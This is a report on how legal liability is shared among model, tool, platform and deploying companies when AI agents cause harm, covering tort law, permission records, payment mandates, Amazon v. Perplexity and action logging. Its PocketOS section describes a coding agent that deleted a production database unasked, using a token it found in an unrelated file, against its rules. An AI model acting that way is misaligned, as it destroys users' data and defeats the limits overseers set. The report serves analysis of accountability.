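# Allocating responsibility among model, tool and platform providers when an AI agent causes harm

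## The companies behind an agent and the two questions of liability

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing the steps itself and acting on other computer systems. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, manage calendars and buy goods. Most current agents plan with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Usually one company trained the model, a second built the agent around it, and others own the shops, banks or databases where the agent works. When an agent causes harm, as a coding agent did in April 2026 by deleting the production database of a company called PocketOS, several companies may have contributed. Who bears the loss depends on the law and on what the surviving records show about the agent's permissions and actions.

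### How an instruction becomes an action

Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to handle booking changes, and a customer writes in to cancel a flight. Roughly five things happen.

1. The agency's software sends the model the customer's message, along with a list of tools that the model may ask for. Each entry gives the tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs, such as a booking reference.
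2. The model works out a plan and replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the cancellation tool and fills in a reference.
3. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or the orchestration layer, reads the call and runs the tool.
4. The tool sends a command to the airline's reservation system, which marks the seat as cancelled.
5. The software passes the result back to the model, which asks for another tool or writes its answer to the customer.

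Only step 4 affects the flight. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. This matters legally because whoever controls the code between the plan and the act can check the booking reference, refuse the command or ask a person first.

The opportunity to check an agent's action before it happens depends on where the tool runs. In the great majority of the tool traffic that Anthropic describes, the customer's own application runs the tool. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and a single request can set off several searches or code runs before the customer's application receives anything. Anthropic then supplies both the model and the tool, and the application usually receives an account of what ran only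 afterwards. Shell commands, file editing and browser control use a mixed arrangement, in which Anthropic designs the interface and trains its Claude models to use it, but the customer's code carries out the commands.

The model also receives a description of each tool but not its code. If the agency's cancellation tool cancels every ticket in a group booking and its description omits this, the model cannot detect it before using the tool. To the airline, the result could look the same as if the model had requested the wrong cancellations.

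### Who the parties are and what each can see

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the parties into seven categories. IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and its discussion paper reports the views of a working group of lawyers, officials, academics and company staff (OpenAI, Google and Meta all had people in it) that met between March and May 2026. The group called its categories "helpful archetypes rather than watertight legal definitions". A working annex goes through what each party does and does not control. With slightly different names, and with the host platform added, the division looks like this:

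| Party | Role | What it can change | What it cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and supplies the model that plans the agent's actions | Training, safety tests, limits on use; access, if customers reach the model through its servers | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
| Tool provider | Supplies an interface through which the agent acts | The tool's code, access controls and rate limits | When the agent will call the tool, and in what context |
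| Agent platform | Offers a service on which developers build and run agents | Terms of use, the models and apps on offer, its own security | The final form of the agent and its use |
| System provider | Combines model, tools and instructions into a finished agent | Built-in instructions, choice of tools, approval and monitoring features | How the deployer relies on the agent; the quality of the deployer's data |
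| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | The agent's rights to read, write or delete data; oversight procedures | Flaws in the system's design; outages of other companies' tools |
| End user | Gives the agent tasks | Prompts, monitoring, approvals at set points | The same flaws and outages |
| Host platform | Runs the service on which the agent acts | Who may enter its systems, and which commands it accepts | The agent's instructions and the model calls behind its actions |

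IMDA's remaining category is the third party who suffers harm. When the group worked through a hypothetical case in which an agent damages a cloud provider's servers, it put the cloud provider in this category. The annex describes third parties as having only "limited control", which is right for a bystander whose data leaks but less convincing for a company that decides which commands its own servers will accept and whether a deletion takes effect at once. The group partly conceded this when it asked whether such companies should guard against agents, for instance with the CAPTCHA tests that keep automated visitors out of websites.

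People use the word "platform" for two different kinds of business here. The owner of an agent platform has knowingly entered the agent business. A host platform is a business whose systems the agent acts on, and its owner may never have agreed to deal with agents. The airline in the example is a host platform. If it publishes the application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside software can send to its reservation system, it is also a tool provider.

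Such overlaps are common. A model provider that sells a finished assistant is also a system provider, and IMDA says a deployer that builds its own agent in-house may also be a system or platform provider. It is therefore more useful to ask what a company did in a particular incident than what kind of company it is. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes three roles: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. IMDA's longer list helps most when the fault may lie in a tool or an interface, which the Act's roles do not single out.

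No party sees everything that happens. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. In the arrangement it studies, the model provider logs the time, session and customer account of each model call, but doesn't see what the agent then does in the outside world. The affected service sees the harmful actions and the network traffic, but can't tell from them which model provider or customer to contact. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

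Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can close the gap in a single case, using platform records and legal process, but doubt that anyone can do so as fast as agents will produce incidents. They also leave out agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, where no outside model provider holds a log. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises a related question about who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model, which anyone may download, and hosts it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company.

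### Compensating the victim and dividing the cost

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that placing every regulatory obligation on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, because no actor has a complete picture of the system. That is a fair point about regulation, but compensation is different because the law can decide separately who must pay the victim and how the liable companies then divide the cost. A company may have to compensate a victim in full and still recover most of the money from the others.

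The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* recounts an example from the statement in which a National Health Service trust is liable to a patient harmed through an AI tool, and then seeks a payment from the tool's developer. The trust cannot escape the patient's claim by blaming the developer (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *New tech, old law*, 2026).

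The victim needs a legal ground for a claim against a person or a company, since an agent is not a legal person. Say the travel agency's agent cancels the wrong traveller's ticket, and she pays $900 for a new one. She may have a contract with the agency, but she probably has none with the system provider. Under the rule of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, so without a contract she cannot rely on whatever the system provider promised the agency.

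The victim would normally use tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to sue companies with which she has no contract. Negligence occurs when someone who owes the victim a duty of care fails to take reasonable care and harm results. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm that its defective product or dangerous activity causes, however careful it was. In both cases, the victim must normally show that the defendant's carelessness, product or activity caused the loss. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, adds that the injured party generally bears the burden of proof in negligence, although lawmakers and courts sometimes ease it where the facts are technically hard to establish.

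If a court finds the agency, the system provider and the tool provider all liable for the $900, joint and several liability allows the traveller to recover the whole sum from any one of them. Under the alternative FindLaw describes, she can recover from each company only the share attributable to it, so if one is bankrupt, she goes without that share. As *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* notes, joint and several liability moves the risk of a bankrupt wrongdoer from the victim to the other wrongdoers.

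A company that has paid the traveller may then seek contribution, which is a claim against the others liable for the same loss. In England and Wales, under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, the court sets an amount that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. This can range from nothing to full reimbursement. According to Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, many US states have adopted all or part of a 1955 uniform act that divides the cost equally. In the example, each company would bear $300, even if the logs showed that one was almost entirely to blame.

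Who is liable to the victim and how the companies share the loss are separate questions, but the answer to the first can limit the answer to the second. The English Act lets a company claim contribution only from someone who was liable to the victim. If the traveller never had a claim against the tool provider, the agency cannot get contribution from it, however faulty the tool was. The agency would instead need an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover its loss, and the Act does not affect such promises.

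Contracts between the companies therefore have much of their effect after the victim has been paid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contract allocates loss between deployer and provider, but not to the person harmed. But when the deployer is itself the victim, as PocketOS was, its agreements with its suppliers may limit what it can recover from them.

Lawyers disagree about how well existing law will handle harm caused by AI agents. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain whether that law is suitable. Harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that run with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Most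 of IMDA's group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though they expected claimants to struggle to prove their claims.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that without new infrastructure to tie each agent to a legal person in real time, the harm agents do will not be traceable to anyone clearly identifiable. That seems too strong, because the patient in the hospital example knows which trust treated her, and investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI. The doubt that Bengio and colleagues raise is harder to answer, because a court can know every company involved and still not know whose design choice caused the harm.

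### Four kinds of record

Records can help allocate responsibility when an agent causes harm. The four most important kinds are contracts, permissions, approvals and action logs. The first three record what the agent was allowed to do, and the action log records what it did.

A **contract** can show which uses the parties agreed on, what each promised the other, and who accepted which risks, but it rarely covers individual actions. The travel agency's agreement with its system provider might allow "booking management" but not specify whether the agent may cancel a ticket without being asked.

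A **permission** is more specific. It may be an instruction to the agent, a setting that lets it read data but not delete them, or an access token (a digital key that a system accepts as proof of authority). Permissions help to establish scope, meaning the actions the agent was allowed to take. But a token that gives access to every booking in the airline's system shows only that the agent was able to cancel the wrong traveller's ticket. It is weak evidence that anyone at the agency wanted the agent to have that power.

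An **approval** is a person's consent to a particular action. It can show that the person had a chance to stop the agent, which exposes them to liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticizes current rules for exposing the supervisor who approves the last step but not the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error. A record of the approval alone also omits what was on the supervisor's screen, which may matter more than the approval itself.

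The **action log** is the time-ordered record of what the agent received, decided, called and changed. In OpenAI's interface, each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match the two. For the cancelled ticket, a good log could show whether the model's call specified the wrong booking, or specified the right one and the tool cancelled another. But the entries are often split among different companies, and the traveller starts with none of them. The model provider may hold the call, the agency or its system provider the record of execution, and the airline the record of the cancellation.

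## How permission is recorded, and how the records conflict

An agent usually gets its permissions from several people. A lawyer drafts the contract, an engineer writes standing rules and creates access tokens, a user types the task, and somebody may click "approve" just before the agent acts. Hardly anyone compares these records while the agent is working properly. After an accident, the companies involved may find that one record allows what another forbids, and each will tend to rely on the record that favors it.

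### Five layers of permission

Contract terms, including the terms of use that a host platform publishes for all its account holders, set the outer limits of an agent's permission. They bind people and companies, not software, so they can support a claim after a breach but cannot stop the agent while it is acting.

The user's instruction is narrower. "Fix the failing test" or "book a cheap flight to Oslo" records the purpose of the work but leaves nearly all the steps open, so people can later disagree about whether permission for the task covered a step the user never mentioned.

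The system provider or the deployer writes standing rules that apply to every task, such as "never delete files without asking". The software adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. A model usually follows these rules, but no mechanism forces it to.

Servers enforce the permissions that access tokens grant. The software acting for an account sends its token with each command, and the receiving server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the command before running it. A scope can limit which resources the holder may access, which operations it may carry out, and for how long. If a token allows only reading, the server will refuse a deletion even when the model has broken every rule in its prompt.

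A valid token, like the travel agency's token for every booking, proves only technical access. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. Such a token identifies the account it belongs to, but not who is using it, for what purpose, or whether the account's owner has agreed. Legal authority depends on that agreement. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly says that agent protocols in general can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority.

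Approval of a single action is the most specific layer of permission. The software holds the action until a person responds to a prompt. If the user has turned off these prompts to save time, the record shows a general setting instead of consent to the particular action.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host, and used Cursor, a coding tool whose agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was the model provider and Cursor the system provider. Railway was the host platform, and also the tool provider, because the agent acted through its API. PocketOS was the deployer and the first victim.

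The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Some reports misdate the incident. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so the date was Friday 24 April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found login details that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It looked for a token that would authorize the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. The agent sent Railway's API a single volumeDelete command with the token and the volume's identifier. In nine seconds, this deleted the volume, which held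 the production database with the customers' live data.

The volume's backups were lost with it, so PocketOS restored its service from the newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

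On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported. The recovery changes the size of the claim more than its nature. The remaining losses are mostly a lost weekend, for PocketOS and for customers who had no dealings with Cursor or Railway, and the labour of rebuilding records that Railway later recovered.

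### What each layer allowed

| Layer | Record in the PocketOS case | Did it allow the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and published terms | Railway's API documentation, with a warning that the command permanently deletes the volume; Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails against destructive commands | Neither document settles who at PocketOS could order a deletion |
| User's instruction | A routine task in staging | No |
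| Standing rules | No destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them; no guessing | Not if read by their purpose, though the wording covers only git |
| Access token | Access to everything in the Railway account | Yes |
| Approval of the action | None reported | No |

The token was the only layer that allowed the deletion and the only one that Railway's server could check. The task, the rules and any approval settings were on PocketOS's side, inside Cursor, so Railway could not have known that the command went against them.

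The standing rules are less clear than Crane suggests. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so a lawyer for Cursor could argue that the rule against overwriting code history did not apply. That defence would be weak, because an act is not permitted just because no rule bans it, and the rule plainly implies caution about deleting a live database. Still, a list of forbidden acts leaves gaps that nobody notices until an agent does something the list doesn't cover.

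We know the wording of these rules mainly because Crane asked the agent to explain itself. In its reply, which Crane calls a confession, the agent quoted the rules, listed the ways it had broken them, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is weaker evidence than the testimony Crane takes it for, because a model that receives an accusing question will produce a plausible answer, not a record of the computation that led to the command. The reply is decent evidence that the rules were in the prompt, which others can check against the project files. An investigator who wanted to know why the agent ran the deletion would need the log made at the time, provided that nobody could have altered it since.

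Crane also leaves open whether Cursor was set to ask for confirmation before running commands. If PocketOS had turned confirmation off, it gave up a chance to stop the deletion, but if confirmation was on and Cursor never asked, the fault looks more like Cursor's. Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation of guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" capable of destroying production systems. When Tom's Hardware wrote about the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the published account comes from PocketOS and Railway.

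### Railway's delay and PocketOS's token

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, explains that the command carried a valid token and that the API ran it as it would a command from any automated script. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their accounts, had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such delay. Railway has since added one, announcing in *Changelog #0288* that one command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database".

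A support thread suggests that Railway knew about the difference beforehand. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a customer's report of deleting the wrong volume through the same API command on 13 April 2026, with a request to recover the production data. The customer had been trying to resolve a conflict between two volumes that stopped the database from starting. A Railway employee answered that the command deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. The answer has no exact date, but its relative timestamp points to mid-April, about a week before the PocketOS deletion.

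PocketOS could use the thread to argue that Railway had seen this accident happen and had left the API as it was. Railway could reply that its documentation already warned customers plainly, since the employee quoted the warning. Knowledge within the company was uneven. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, on hearing of the PocketOS deletion, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The thread also weakens one of Railway's explanations, stressed by Abdelwahab, that a human knows production from staging while an agent often does not. Eleven days earlier, a customer had apparently made much the same mistake without an agent.

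The two accounts of the backups differ less than they seem to. Crane, writing before the recovery, believed the backups were gone and quoted a line in Railway's documentation according to which wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site. PocketOS could not see this on the Saturday, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell the company whether recovery was possible.

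PocketOS and Railway disagree about how far Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists a token for one workspace and a token for one project, which can be limited further to a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token was account-scoped, the broadest kind. Crane is wrong about environments and projects but may be right about operations, because nothing in Railway's description of the three token types limits a token to managing domains. Only the separate OAuth route, which Railway designed for outside apps, lets the user grant detailed permissions one by one. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for that environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the same volume.

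PocketOS is open to criticism for leaving a powerful, long-lived token in a file that the agent could read. Abdelwahab mentions this only briefly, in a closing remark that agents should not be using "a token sitting in a config file". Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Railway partly concedes the point, since Abdelwahab admits that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would give an agent permission to delete volumes. By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS knowingly did. The agent got its access from two ordinary decisions, about where to keep a token and which files a coding tool may open, neither of which appeared to involve deleting databases.

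### Credentials that identify the agent and its principal

Some of the remedies are simple. Crane wants hosts to limit tokens to named operations and to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account's owner. Railway points to its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A user signs in through the browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the disk. Abdelwahab adds that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because the agent may still send a permitted command to the wrong target.

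Others want the credential itself to carry more information. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. The user and the agent would each have a digital credential, and a delegation token would link the two and state what the user allows the agent to do. The receiving server could then tell the agent apart from its user, and an investigator could trace the delegation back to a person. The paper also proposes turning permissions written in ordinary language into access settings that a machine can enforce and an auditor can read.

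In the PocketOS case, a delegation token would have had to describe the staging task, and Railway's server could have refused a command aimed at production. This safeguard would have worked only if Railway had also stopped accepting the old token. As long as a host accepts plain bearer tokens, an agent that finds one can use it to avoid the delegation token's limits.

Blycha and colleagues go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register agents and data as legal objects, each tied to one or more identified legal persons. It would cryptographically attach a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate, to each object. When an agent tried to act, the system would test the act against that instrument, including whatever legislation and court decisions applied at that moment. If no rule allowed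 the act, the system would at least record the refusal and the person responsible for the agent.

Registration would have added little for PocketOS, because everybody knew from the start whose agent it was. It would be more useful when an unidentified agent attacks a stranger's server. The test before each act might have saved the database, but it depends on somebody having written the right rule, and PocketOS's rules did not mention cloud volumes. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits of their design.

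### A payment mandate with a limit

Payments are a better place to test signed permissions, because software can compare a purchase's price, seller and date with a rule. A payment mandate is a statement of what an agent may buy, signed by the user with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed these terms and that nobody has changed them since.

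Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, records a user's permission in signed mandates. In the version Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to shop alone signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A further mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

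Suppose a user signs a mandate on 1 July that lets an agent spend up to £100 in total on groceries from two named shops until the end of the month.

1. On 3 July the agent spends £45 at the first shop. The shop checks the signature, the date, the type of goods and the amount, and accepts.
2. On 12 July it spends £38 at the second shop, which makes the same checks. The total is now £83.
3. On 20 July it submits an order for £29 to the first shop. The total would be £112, which is £12 over the limit.

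The first shop knows only about its own two orders, which total £74, so it has no reason to refuse. Only someone who sees both shops' sales, such as the user's bank or the company that runs the agent, can catch the overspend. Because the signature guarantees the limit but doesn't track spending against it, a mandate scheme has to give one party the job of keeping the total. That party is an obvious target for a claim if the third order goes through.

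This is a large improvement on an instruction such as "don't spend too much on food", because anyone can compare the mandate with the three payments and see that the agent exceeded its scope, and by how much. Disputes will move to whatever the mandate leaves out. Goodwin expects this in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), since no user can foresee every detail of a transaction. Suppose the first shop had refunded £12 for a missing item on 15 July. The third order is within the mandate if the refund is deducted, which brings the total to exactly £100, and outside it otherwise. The signature doesn't help decide whether to deduct the refund.

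A mandate also doesn't help a user who dislikes a purchase that met all its conditions, because it is then evidence against the user.

### When an agent's payment is unauthorised

If the bank lets the £29 order through, any refund claim by the user will depend on whether the payment was authorised. In the UK, the payment provider generally bears the cost of unauthorised payments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Ashurst describes the same test in the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2).

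Consent is easy to establish when a person presses "pay". Pinsent Masons doubts that it is as easy with agents, because a user who sets a budget of £100 a month has not agreed to any particular payment. This is a problem for vague budgets, but probably a smaller one for a precise mandate. PSD2 lets a payer consent to a series of payments in any form agreed with the provider. If the bank has agreed to accept the mandate as consent, the £45 and £38 payments look authorised and the £29 payment does not.

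Everything changes if the bank never saw the mandate. Many users will simply give the agent their card details and agree the limit with the company that runs it. The bank then receives what looks like an ordinary card payment, and the user may have to pursue the agent's provider instead. In the United States, a consumer who hands over a card or login may bear the cost of the agent's mistakes, although the big card networks voluntarily protect cardholders beyond what federal law requires. As for the quarrel between the user and the agent's provider, Goodwin find that US payment statutes do not resolve it. Courts would have to fall back on common law and decide case by case, largely on what records exist. (The legal effect of exceeding authority is a subject of its own.)

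PSD2 also has a rule on proof, Article 72, that bears directly on the difference between access and authority. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and suffered no technical breakdown. Even then, the recorded use of a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking login, is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the customer authorised the payment. This matters for agents because an agent with the customer's credentials will leave much the same record whether or not it stays within its instructions.

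EU lawmakers are replacing the directive, partly with a regulation that will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament had yet to vote, and on 2 November Berryman (2026) stressed in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that "nothing is law yet". Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication. Article 72 will therefore govern agents' payments for some time. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and unauthorised payments need to change for agents.

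The payments rule does not apply to cloud storage, but its reasoning would help PocketOS answer Railway's point that the command carried a valid token.

### When the user agrees and the host platform refuses

A mandate records only the user's permission, but the agent must also enter someone else's system, and the owner may not want it there. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns this conflict.

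Perplexity's web browser Comet, released in 2025, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on the user's behalf. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. The user has an Amazon account and has asked for the help, so the user's permission is clear.

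Amazon had refused to give its own permission. Before Comet's release, it told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and on 31 October 2025 it sent a formal demand to stop. In that letter, Amazon (2025) alleged that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out until the two companies reached terms, and had then broken that agreement. Much of the dispute is about identification. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the Assistant and allowed Amazon to block it.

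Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, the host platform's refusal overrode the user's permission.

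The appeal court lifted the ban on 4 August, but on a different point. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act applies to a person who gains entry, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer and never directly with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity to get in.

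Because the court decided the case on the question of "access", it never decided whose permission counts. Its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) favours the host. Power Ventures caused messages to go out through Facebook with users' consent, and the court held it liable for continuing after Facebook told it to stop. In that case the judges assumed that the company itself accessed Facebook. The new ruling may therefore give little protection to a provider whose agent runs in the provider's cloud and connects to the shop from there, since the provider's own computers would be making contact. The Ninth Circuit left open what would follow if Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. It also left open claims in tort and Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

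Amazon has since turned to those terms. It asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 20 September Amazon began to block Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and the next day it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both actions rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

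Users have more reason to worry about the wording of that notice than Perplexity or Meta do. The court held that the user is the one who accesses the store, so the user may also be breaking a promise to Amazon by sending an agent. The ruling protected the agent's provider from one statute but made the user the natural defendant under another body of law, even if Amazon would be foolish to sue its own customers.

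*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) tries to resolve the deadlock. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the account's existing privileges. The user must be able to revoke this right, and the agent may not exceed the user's own permissions. The paper then builds an economic model in which a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before bargaining over the gains.

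If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until users and agent providers have spent money adapting to its site, then demand a share or shut them out. They foresee this and invest too little. If the user alone decides, that threat weakens, but the agent provider spends too little on safety because it does not bear all the harm its agent does to the platform and to third parties. Zhang and Xu propose that the platform must admit any agent that meets a checkable standard and may refuse any other. The standard would require explicit authorisation by the user, revocability, an audit trail, and limits on traffic and on the data the agent takes.

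Their simulations favour this arrangement, but they use illustrative values and do not estimate any real dispute. The arrangement would help in allocating responsibility because an agent could not gain access without leaving the records that an investigator would later need. It would also largely answer Amazon's complaint that agents do not identify themselves. But the definition bars an agent from exceeding the user's existing contractual permissions, and Amazon's terms already deny users permission to send unauthorised agents. A certificate would therefore change nothing for these users unless legislation also overrode such terms.

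## What an action log contains and when it can be trusted

Suppose the travel agency's customer asked to cancel booking 4128, and the agent cancelled 4182, somebody else's booking. The agency had allowed the agent to cancel bookings, so its permissions don't explain the mistake. The action log can show where the wrong number first appeared, if the software recorded the number at each step and nobody has altered the log since.

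### One entry, field by field

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the data software records about its own work. The basic record is a span, a timed entry for one operation, such as calling a model or running a tool. Spans from the same task share an identifier and together make up a trace. When programs from different companies use the same field names, an investigator can compare their logs directly. Honeycomb, which sells software for reading such records, says Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can already produce them.

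The conventions for AI are unfinished, and the field names may still change. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* still lists the fields but marks them as moved. The table below applies the conventions to the mistaken cancellation. Its agent and model fields come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and its tool-call fields come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

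| Part of the entry | Example | OpenTelemetry field | Status | Who else may hold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:06 to 14:03:07 | Start and end of the span | Always present | Model provider and airline, by their own clocks |
| Agent | booking-agent, version 2.3 | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Expected where available | System provider |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Expected where available | Model provider |
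| Instruction | "Cancel 4128", plus the standing rules | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Off unless switched on | Model provider, which received both |
| Tool | cancel_booking | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | Model provider |
| Arguments | Booking 4182 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Off unless switched on | Model provider and airline |
| Permission used | Token for every booking | None | None | Airline, which checked the token |
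| Approval | Nobody asked for one | None | None | Nobody outside the agency and its system provider |
| Result | "Cancelled" | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off unless switched on | Airline |
| Link to other entries | Identifiers of the call and the trace | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` and the trace identifier | Recommended if available | Any company that kept the same identifier |

A real log would spread these details over several spans. With the default settings, it would show that the agent used the cancellation tool at 14:03 but not which booking it cancelled. The conventions require an error type when an operation fails, but this operation succeeded, even though it cancelled the wrong ticket.

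The project deliberately leaves out the contents because instructions and outputs are often long and sensitive, so storing them costs money and may break privacy rules. A company that switches the fields on may still filter or shorten the messages. For a liability dispute, the default is nearly the opposite of what one would want, because it keeps a record of how much text the model processed but drops the booking number.

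The field naming the model's provider can also be wrong. OpenTelemetry warns that the logging software fills it in from the information available to it, which may not identify the actual provider. Several companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a log can label another company's model "openai". A claimant should check the name of the model that answered and the address of the server before deciding whom to sue.

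The conventions have no field for permission or approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* attributes this to their being written for developers tracing a fault, who want to know which version of the software ran, rather than for auditors, who want to know who authorised the agent and under what limits. A company can add its own fields, though others may not know how to read them. A permission field should not contain the token, since anyone who read the log could then use it. The token's identifier, its scope and the purpose it was created for would be enough. In the PocketOS case, such an entry would have shown that an agent working in staging was using a token meant for web domains. An approval entry would need the approver's name, the time and the exact text on the approver's screen.

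### Matching entries from different companies

The agency's log and the airline's log describe the same cancellation from two ends, and an investigator has to find the matching entries. A finalised proposal for the Model Context Protocol sets out how to pass a shared identifier along with a tool call. The agent's software adds a value named `traceparent`, such as this one:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

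The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 identify the whole trace, and the 16 after that identify the span that made the call. The last two show, among other things, whether the caller may have recorded the trace. If the airline saves this value with its own entry, anyone with access to both logs can search for the same 32 characters. The proposal mainly standardizes the field's name, because the match fails if one company looks for a name the other didn't use.

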